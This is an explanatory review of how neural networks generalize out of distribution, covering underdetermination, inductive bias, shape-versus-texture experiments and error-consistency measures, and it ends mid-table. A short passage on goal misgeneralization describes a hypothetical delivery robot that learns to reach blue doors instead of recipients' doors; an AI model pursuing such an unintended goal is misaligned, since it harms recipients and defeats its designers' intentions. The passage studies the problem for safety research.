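# Whether neural networks generalize out of distribution as humans do, and whether that makes their learned goals predictable

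## How training data, inductive biases and learned goals are connected

Out-of-distribution generalization is the behaviour of a trained machine-learning system on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. Most research on it concerns neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using millions or billions of numbers (weights) that are adjusted during training. A network that does well on familiar inputs can behave in many different ways on unfamiliar ones, and the training examples do not determine which. Psychologists and computer scientists compare how networks and people respond to unfamiliar inputs. The comparison also matters to AI safety, because developers train systems to pursue objectives and then use them in situations unlike anything in training. If networks generalized as people do, people might be able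 to predict what a trained system would pursue in those situations.

### Fitting a function to examples

The simplest case is an image classifier, a function that takes an image and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Training starts with a sample of images that people have labelled. An algorithm, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, then changes the network's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error on a few examples. The final weights define one of the vast number of functions the network could express.

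The training error is the fraction of training images that the function mislabels, and the true risk is the probability that it mislabels a new image. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so developers estimate it on images they held back at random. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that classical learning theory connects training error to true risk by assuming that training images and new images are independent draws from the same probability distribution.

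A distribution shift violates that assumption because the inputs a system receives in use come from a different distribution than its training inputs. Inputs that differ systematically in this way are out of distribution (OOD). How far out they lie depends partly on the comparison a researcher picks. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a shift to photographs from another city or from another continent, where the choice affects whether a correlation in the training data still counts as generalizing. Theory offers no guarantees for OOD inputs in general, as Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*.

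### The cow on the beach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. If every cow were on grass and every camel on sand, the network could fit the data by learning to recognize the animals, or by learning that green backgrounds mean cow and beige ones mean camel. Both rules would have zero training error and a perfect score on held-out photographs of the same kind, but they would give different answers for a cow on a beach.

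Suppose the training pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand. Two animals and two backgrounds make four kinds of picture, so the training data fix the right label for two of them. A cow on sand and a camel on grass can each take either label, so four different functions fit the data perfectly, including one that labels everything "cow" except a camel on sand. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of picture. If the training set covers 500 of them, 2 to the power of 524 functions fit it without error. This is called underdetermination: the data rule out many functions, but many others still fit.

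Image classifiers can fail when a familiar animal appears in an unfamiliar setting. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. It tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal. They also ran a controlled test using images from wildlife cameras at twenty sites in the American Southwest. Their network misclassified 19.06% of animal images from sites it had trained on and 41.04% from new sites, though the region and species were the same. Cropping the images to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the surrounding scenery cannot be the only cause.

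More varied data help narrow down what a network learns. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that if 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in pastures and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable clue. Each exception in the data eliminates some of the rules a network could learn, but in practice many remain.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) first illustrates the problem with a small model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference, not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5. In the paper's simulation,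 parameter pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

The same team trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Two copies gave different answers for about half of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with about a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

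Using the ordinary test score to pick the copy that would do best on ObjectNet would have been close to guessing. Spearman's rho, which compares how the copies rank on the two scores, was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.47. Rho is +1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. (Without ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a copy's two ranks and n is the number of copies.)

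### What breaks the tie

Many functions can fit the same training data, but training returns only one. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the data equally well. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 definition of bias, repeated in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), covers "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" except mere consistency with the training examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes from the "no free lunch" theorems that every learner needs such a bias. No algorithm generalizes well on most functions, so a learner has to favour some kinds of function in advance.

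A bias can be a restriction, where the learner cannot express certain functions, or a preference, where it can express them but tends to learn others. In large networks, the biases are mostly preferences. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Ordinary networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Networks that flexible can also express the background rule, so their design does not exclude the wrong answer on the beach.

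Part of the preference comes from the architecture, which is the fixed structure of the network's computations. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it has a built-in assumption that a local pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer, the design behind large language models, splits its input into pieces, such as fragments of words, and repeatedly updates each piece with a weighted mixture of the others. It has fewer built-in assumptions about which pieces belong together and has to learn this from data.

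The training procedure adds inductive biases of its own. In linear regression with more features than examples, infinitely many solutions fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from a suitable starting point finds the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, even though the training objective includes no term that rewards small coefficients.

Earlier training is also a source of inductive bias for later training. Pre-training is a long first round on a large, general body of data, in which a language model typically learns to predict missing or following words. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights with examples of a particular task, sometimes only a few hundred, so pre-training determines where the search begins. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge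 how similar two sentences are. The resulting models were about equally good at the task, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Many researchers summarize the bias of neural networks as a preference for simple functions, but this is not enough to predict whether a network will recognize a cow on a beach. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a single function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and that they know of no theorem linking it to good generalization. For example, "mostly green" is a short rule in terms of pixel colours, while "cow" is short only for someone who already has the concept of a cow. Researchers also cannot yet infer the bias from a network's design. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that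 they lack precise terms for comparing architectures and have to train and test them instead.

### From labels to goals

Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled answers with a numerical reward. The system acts, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Like the labels, the reward covers only situations that occurred in training.

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot by rewarding it for every parcel left at the recipient's door, and every recipient in the training town has a blue door. "Go to the recipient's door" and "go to a blue door" then earn the same reward. In a town with doors of many colours, the robot might steer well through traffic but leave the parcel at a stranger's blue door. Its learned goal would then be to reach blue doors, because a learned goal is the outcome a trained system competently pursues, even when that outcome differs from what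 training rewarded. Researchers have produced this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, in small game-playing agents. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about wishes or experience.

This suggests an argument about AI safety. More than one goal fits the training data. The network's inductive bias determines which of these goals it learns. If that bias is human-like, people can predict which goal the network will learn, much as they can guess how a new colleague will interpret an incomplete instruction. The first premise is well supported, and the second is true almost by definition. Nearly all of the dispute is about the third step, where writers on AI safety disagree about both the empirical claim that the bias is human-like and the inference that a human-like bias makes the goal predictable.

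### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Debates about this argument often slide between claims that need separate evidence:

1. The network generalizes as people do. It gives the same responses to new cases as people give, including the same mistakes.
2. People can foresee how it generalizes, from what they know of its training.
3. Some available measurement can forecast how it generalizes, such as a test score or an examination of its internal workings.
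4. The result is what its designers wanted.

Any of these can hold while the other three fail. For example, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) report in a review of research on human generalization that people learning a curved (quadratic) relation between two quantities tend to approximate it with a straight line. A network that straightened the curve beyond the range of its training examples would be human-like but wrong, because its designers wanted the curve. They could easily fail to predict the error, since not everyone knows that people do this, and a test within the training range would not reveal it.

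Someone who looks through the training photographs, and knows that networks have taken shortcuts like the background rule before, can predict that the network will label a cow on a beach as a camel. But people do not make that mistake, the designers did not want it, and the network's perfect test score does not reveal it.

Suppose all the cow pictures came from one camera and all the camel pictures from another, and the network sorts them by the faint noise from each camera's sensor. Engineers can swap the noise between images to measure how much the network depends on it and predict which pictures it will misclassify. But people can't see the noise, so they don't use it themselves or think to suspect that the network does, and no designer asked the network to use it.

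A network can also generalize the way its designers want without generalizing like a person. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment in which people and rats learned to sort items into categories that depend on two features at once, so that no simple rule works. Both learned the training items, but on new items the rats did about as well as before, while the people did much worse. A network that generalized like the rats would please its designers, but if success varied with the random seed, as it did for pixelated photographs, they might not have been able to predict it from intuition or the ordinary test score.

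The claims are related, because once researchers have established that a network is human-like for some kind of case, they can show people new cases of that kind and use their answers to forecast the network's. This is a weaker form of prediction than working out the network's responses by reflection alone, which also requires people to know how they themselves would respond. It also leaves open whether the outcome is desirable, since "human-like" describes the responses and does not mean they are good or safe.

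### People as the yardstick, and how far they agree

Despite how people did against the rats, there are three reasons to use them as the standard. The main one is that people's concepts determine what counts as correct. "Camel" is the wrong label for the beach cow because people call that animal a cow, not because of anything in the training photographs. The same is true of goals that developers express in ordinary words, such as "help the customer". People would also have to make the predictions. Finally, they cope well with many shifts, which Ilievski and colleagues attribute to common-sense expectations about objects and other people that come from evolution and experience.

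People still fail out of distribution, and they do so in different ways. Ilievski and colleagues mention stereotyping as a human form of overgeneralization. In a category-learning study by Donkin and colleagues, cited by Thalmann and Schulz, about a third of participants relied on a simple rule that was clearly not the best fit for the categories. People differ in which features of a task they consider relevant, and small changes in instructions can alter how they understand the task.

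A comparison between networks and people needs a human-to-human ceiling, which is how often two people agree with each other on the same items under the same instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 ambiguous pictures each allow two answers, that two people agree on 80 of them, and that a network agrees with a typical person on 76. The network is 24 points short of perfect agreement but only 4 short of the human ceiling. Two observers guessing at random would agree on about 50, so the network has covered 26 of the 30 points between chance and the ceiling, or 87%. Networks also need to be compared with one another in this way, because a single training run may not be typical. The 50 ImageNet copies differed only in their seed, yet they disagreed on half of the ObjectNet photographs.

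The ceiling also limits how much a human-like bias could reveal about a network's goals. If people split evenly between two interpretations of what "help the customer" requires in some unfamiliar situation, a network could adopt either one and still be as human-like as any of them. An observer who knew only that the network was human-like would have a 50% chance of predicting which interpretation it adopted.

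## Texture and shape: experiments with conflicting cues

A photograph of a cow on a beach shows whether a network labels a picture by the animal or the background, because the two cues conflict. Researchers have used the same method to compare two properties of the animal itself, its shape and its texture. A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network could learn to label cats by either. A picture with the outline of one animal and the surface of another shows which cue the network uses, and people can label the same picture for comparison.

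Until about 2018, many researchers assumed that image networks recognize objects by shape, with early layers detecting edges and later layers combining them into parts and whole objects. Some results did not fit this view, because networks could still classify images with scrambled shapes and did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but not its texture.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

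Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the two explanations against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. The elephant texture was a close-up of elephant skin. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The team kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

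They then combined the pictures by style transfer, in which an algorithm produces an image that matches the layout of one picture and the statistics of another's surface patterns. One result is a cat with elephant skin. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. The two categories were the same in 80 of these, which left 1,200 images whose shape and texture conflicted.

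Ten people labelled the images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (according to the appendix; the main text gives 300), followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them which category they saw and told them no answer was right or wrong. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same images, and the researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 possible labels into the 16 categories.

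The resulting score is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images that an observer assigned to the shape's category, and N_texture is the number assigned to the texture's category. Shape bias excludes answers that match neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network chooses the shape for 180 images, the texture for 620 and something else for 400. Its shape bias is 180/(180 + 620), or 22.5%.

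People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, became the standard test case in later work. In a control experiment, ten other people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

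Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture was responsible by training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which they repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The repainting usually preserves the object's shape but makes its texture useless for predicting the label. The network had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs.

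Ordinary ImageNet rarely requires a network to learn overall shape. A modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary test photographs. When a network of the same design was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, it did so for only 10.0% of stylized test images.

The jump from 22% to 81% shows that the architecture can learn shape when texture is useless, but not which cue the network would use when both work. The jump is often read as a change in the network's inductive bias, but an inductive bias chooses between rules that fit the training data equally well, and the texture rule no longer fits when the training data is Stylized-ImageNet.

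Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether texture is easier to learn than shape. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, labeled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. On Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter, the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

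Much of the texture bias came from data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to add variety. Standard training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of the picture, and a small crop from an elephant's side contains skin but no outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In separate runs, Hermann and colleagues kept random crops but made them larger, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for three times as long. Shape bias reached 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The architecture and training objective had much smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues concluded that networks and people may differ mainly because they see different data.

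Artificial images make it easier to study which of two equally informative cues a network prefers. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, used ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class combined two of them, so a network could learn the class from either. The test images then paired features from different classes. The network tended to follow whichever feature covered more pixels, and its preferences reversed when the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features. It relied less on a colour whose hue varied during training, or on a feature that was missing from some examples of its class. With size and variability controlled, it had no strong preference for shape, texture or colour. These results come closer than the ImageNet results to showing a true inductive bias, in this case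 towards large, consistent signals.

### Larger models and training with language

Later models moved closer to people, though unevenly. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer (a transformer that takes patches of an image as input) with 22 billion parameters, up from 4 billion in the largest comparable model before it. They reported that it matched people's balance of shape and texture better than any earlier model. One model of this size is not enough to separate the effect of scale from that of its training data.

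The order of training images may matter too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) attributes shape-based recognition to training that imitates the stages of human visual development. The paper's overall score is the median of its per-category scores, so it is not directly comparable with percentages calculated over all images.

Language may also affect how much a network relies on texture, because a name such as "cat" applies to animals with many kinds of fur. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared standard image networks with networks also given language guidance during training. The language-guided networks relied markedly less on texture when tested on conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet.

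But models that used language could still fall far short of the human shape bias of 95.9%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. A version of InstructBLIP had a shape bias of 68.2% when it had to choose a category and 67.1% when it described the image. GPT-4V, a capable general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2023, had one of the lowest scores in the study. A larger language component did not reliably raise the score. These figures are historical, since the models have had several generations of successors.

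### Objections to the images and the score

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff turned the backgrounds of the original conflict images white and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. Shrinking the objects to half their size raised it to 87.7%, since this cuts their textured area to a quarter but the length of their outline only to a half. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images did.

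The background accounts for much of the networks' preference, but people saw the same backgrounds and still chose the shape. This may be because people are better at separating an object from its surroundings. That would still be a difference in how people and networks generalize, though "texture bias" would be a misleading name for it.

The human score also has problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. They also object that the textures contain pieces of shape and colour. For example, a network that responds to the texture made of many bottles may be recognizing small bottles.

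People may not recognize many of the textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 participants to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. A person who cannot identify a texture has little choice but to answer with the shape. This also weakens the control experiment in which people tried to ignore shape, because they may have failed either because they had a strong habit of using shape or because they could not identify the texture.

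The formula discards information about accuracy. As Kim and colleagues note, a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of images and the texture for 48.4%, so its shape bias of 19.5% leaves out the roughly 40% of its answers that matched neither.

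A network can therefore become more "shape-biased" as it gets less accurate. Kim and colleagues tested networks whose numbers they had rounded to different degrees, a technique that saves memory. Coarser rounding raised the networks' shape bias on the standard conflict images but lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Their alternative test, REFINED-BIAS, uses cleaner images of shapes and textures and scores each cue separately by how high the correct label ranks among all the network's possible labels. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 favoured neither cue: texture accounted for 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But the new test uses categories chosen for a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, or a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. It therefore measures how well a network recognizes each cue where that cue is most useful, and does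 not show which cue the network would follow when the two conflict, as in an image of a cat with elephant skin.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much a network depends on a cue in normal recognition, instead of which cue it follows when cues conflict. Using 800 photographs from 16 categories, they weakened a cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people also classified the images, this time by clicking on written names.

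The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept. CLIP is a model trained on images paired with captions.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
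| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from the loss of texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the shapes of parts) and have no inherent texture bias. Better training considerably reduced this dependence on local shape without changing the architecture.

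This conclusion holds only if the alterations were equally severe, and Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that they were not. If shuffling destroys more of the information that distinguishes a car from a boat, any observer will do worse on shuffled images, whatever cue it normally uses. They therefore calculated how well a fixed set of image measurements separates the categories. Separability, J, is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage an alteration does is 1 − J_altered/J_original. If an alteration reduced J from 4 to 1, the damage would be 0.75.

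Jiang and colleagues blurred images to reduce texture and smoothly warped them to disrupt shape, then compared blurred and warped images with similar damage scores. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they depended more on texture after all. But blur is an imperfect way to remove texture because it also damages shape. When Burgert and colleagues checked several filters, blur preserved 66% of an image's measured shape information, while the edge-preserving filter they used preserved 80%. Some of the networks' losses under blur could therefore come from damaged edges. The damage score also depends on the chosen image measurements, which may not capture the information a network or a person uses.

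Neither study settles which cue convolutional networks depend on more, but Burgert and colleagues' own data support part of the original finding about how networks compare with people. Reducing texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by about 2%. Shuffling also lowered the network's accuracy much more than people's, so the network differed from people on both cues. CLIP came within about three percentage points of people in every column, which is the best evidence here that some networks respond to missing cues as people do.

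### New objects and new names

The idea of a shape bias comes from research on how children learn words. In a procedure that Landau, Smith and Jones introduced in 1988, a child sees an unfamiliar object and hears an invented name for it, such as "dax". The child then sees other objects, one with the same shape and others that match the first only in colour, texture or size, and says which is also a dax. From about the age of two, children mostly choose the one with the same shape. This tests inductive bias more directly than labelling a familiar animal does, because a single example of a dax leaves open whether the name depends on shape, colour, texture or size.

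An ImageNet classifier has no label for "dax", so researchers compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the network's internal response to each image. They check which of the other objects has the embedding closest to that of the first. In 2017, Ritter and colleagues tested trained convolutional networks on unfamiliar objects and found that the networks favoured shape over colour. This is compatible with a texture bias, since the test did not set shape against texture.

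Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted the procedure to make that comparison. On the original conflict images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape in 2% of trials. When the researchers removed the background texture, it matched by shape slightly more than half the time. Vision transformers and a network trained on video from a young child's head camera reached 70% to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels reached nearly 100%.

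Some of this shape bias didn't come from learning, since an untrained ResNet-50 also showed a fairly strong shape bias, perhaps because the matching shapes occupied exactly the same pixels. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects around, the models still matched by shape more often than chance. They then combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 unfamiliar textures, the version most like the test for children. Shape bias was lower, and some models preferred texture when the objects were large. With the objects in different positions, the untrained ResNet-50 matched by shape at close to chance and the version trained on ImageNet did so more often, so training had made the network more sensitive to shape.

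The experiment weakens the claim that ordinary training always produces a preference for texture, but it is only indirect evidence of human-like generalization. Similar embeddings for two objects don't show that a model would give them the same name, and no children took the test with these images. The models also varied much more than people do, and their results changed with object size.

### From a preference to a strategy

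A conflict image shows which of two cues determines a network's answer for that image, but the network may still represent the losing cue internally. Hermann and colleagues could recover the shape category from the later layers of networks that usually classified the images by texture. The test also omits some cues a network might use. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on other kinds of images and found that it depended more on colour for medical scans and more on texture for aerial and satellite pictures.

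This limits how well a shape-bias score predicts a network's answers. A forecaster who knew only that ResNet-50 had scored 22% would expect it to choose texture in most conflicts, and would be wrong about most of its shape-or-texture answers after Wolff and Wolff whitened the backgrounds and halved the size of the objects. Knowing how much of the picture each cue covers would have helped the forecaster.

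## Distorted images: accuracy and error consistency

Conflict images test only whether an observer goes by shape or texture. Researchers can test recognition more broadly by adding noise to photographs, blurring them or removing their colour. These changes leave the correct label the same, so researchers can compare how often people and networks fail, and on which images. The second comparison tests human-like generalization more directly, since an observer that generalizes as people do should also make the same mistakes.

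### The model-vs-human benchmark

The standard test of this kind is the model-vs-human benchmark, which Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Five of its 17 datasets each change images in a single way: sketches, line drawings made with an edge filter, black silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and the images with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve distort photographs, for example with noise, low contrast, blur, rotation or false colours, often at several strengths.

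Ninety people classified distorted images in a darkened room, giving 85,120 answers in total. The procedure was much the same as for the conflict images. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. The noise limits feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, a kind of feedback that most of the networks in the study lack. An older set of experiments with the same distortions had shown different images to different people, but here several people judged the same images, so any two observers can be compared image by image.

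### How error consistency works

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never make the same mistake. ("Agree" here means that both are right or both are wrong.) Raw agreement therefore says little about accurate observers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring error consistency with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

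κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies. Kappa is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same images, about 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if their errors overlap less than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 78, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.31.

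In this example, both are right on 69 images, both are wrong on 9, and they disagree on 22. The network fails on 20% of all images, but on 45% of those the person gets wrong (9 of 20). For two observers with 80% accuracy, this share is always 0.2 + 0.8κ, so kappa directly measures how well a person's failure predicts the network's.

Kappa corrects for chance, but differences in accuracy still limit it. Suppose the network is right on 90% of images and the person on 60%. Out of 100 images, the person fails on 40 and the network on 10, so only the network is right on at least 30. Observed agreement therefore cannot exceed 70%. In general, the limit is 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Expected agreement is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, so the highest possible kappa is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, even if the person also fails on every image the network gets wrong. A network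 that never fails has a kappa of 0 with any person who sometimes does, because the two have no errors in common.

Kappa also does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Even a high kappa does not prove that two observers use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that follow different steps but always produce the same list.

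Small samples make kappa imprecise. With 160 images, the size of the benchmark's silhouette dataset, the observed agreement of 78% in the example above has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so kappa could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.51. Averaging over people and datasets narrows the range, but perhaps not enough. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) calculated confidence intervals in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* and concluded that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to distinguish one model from another. Small differences in the published scores are therefore weak evidence about which model is more human-like.

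### Networks agreed with one another but not with people

The 2020 study compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On the conflict images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. ResNet-50's average kappa with people was 0.068, and that of AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, was 0.080. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections and a design modelled on the primate visual system. Its kappa was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

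The conflict images probably exaggerate the gap between networks and people. The benchmark treats the shape category as correct, so a network that follows texture gets most of these images wrong, and the difference in accuracy lowers the maximum possible kappa. For example, if a person scored 80% and a network 20%, kappa could not exceed 0.12. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison because the accuracies were closer. People averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which allows a kappa of up to about 0.56. On silhouettes, networks that did better on ordinary photographs were also more consistent with people. On line drawings there was no such trend, and consistency with people was close to zero.

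The networks agreed with one another more than people did. On line drawings, two networks from different design families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, had a kappa of 0.793. This result and the experiment in which copies of a single network gave different answers for half of the ObjectNet photographs can both hold, because kappa counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and grouping 1,000 labels into 16 categories hides disagreements such as those about a dog's breed.

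### Larger training sets

A year later, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on the full benchmark. The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. Averaged across the 17 datasets, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, was more accurate than people by a wide margin. People still did better on five datasets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflict images and blurred images.

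On those five datasets, more accurate networks made errors more like people's. On the sketches, the errors of some models with very large training sets, including CLIP, were more consistent with people's errors than with those of standard networks. On the other twelve datasets, where the best models were more accurate than people, the errors of more accurate models were no more consistent with people's.

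The ceiling on kappa may explain part of this split. It rises as an improving network approaches human accuracy and falls as the network gets further ahead of people. The twelve datasets therefore show only that better networks' errors don't converge on the images people get wrong, not that the networks stop becoming more human-like in every respect.

A large training set was not enough by itself. CLIP learned from 400 million images and Noisy Student from not many fewer, but Noisy Student had poor error consistency despite its high accuracy. To find out what made CLIP different, the researchers used it to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not make the network more robust. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own method of matching images to captions did badly on distorted images. The researchers concluded that the training method and the architecture have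 to work together.

They also suggested that networks resemble one another so closely because networks trained on the same images may learn the same shortcuts. If so, two copies of one architecture trained on different images should agree less than two different architectures trained on the same images. They found this when they compared training on ImageNet with training on Stylized-ImageNet. The result supports Hermann and colleagues' suggestion that networks and people differ mainly because of their data. If that is right, a low kappa would be poor evidence about inductive bias.

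The benchmark also showed that human-like behaviour on one test need not carry over to another. Five networks had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. They had a higher shape bias than nearly all the other models, but those with stronger adversarial training did worse on ordinary distortions.

### Generative classifiers and blur

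Most image classifiers are discriminative: they learn to map an image directly to a label. A generative classifier instead learns how probable an image is under each label and chooses the label that makes the image most probable. Imagen, a Google text-to-image model, can be used as a generative classifier. Researchers add noise to an image, have the model remove it under a caption for each category in turn, and choose the category whose caption gives the most accurate reconstruction.

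In 2023, Jaini and colleagues reported that Imagen had an error consistency of 0.31 with people and a shape bias of 0.99, which made it the most human-like model on the benchmark at the time. The result seemed to support theories that the brain recognizes objects partly by using an internal model of how images arise.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler explanation for Imagen's scores. Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, while the other models on the benchmark receive 224 by 224. Shrinking an image acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine detail and keeping coarse structure. To test whether this filtering was enough to explain the scores, they blurred or shrank the test images given to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, without retraining it. The table gives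 their results, with accuracy averaged over the 17 datasets.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
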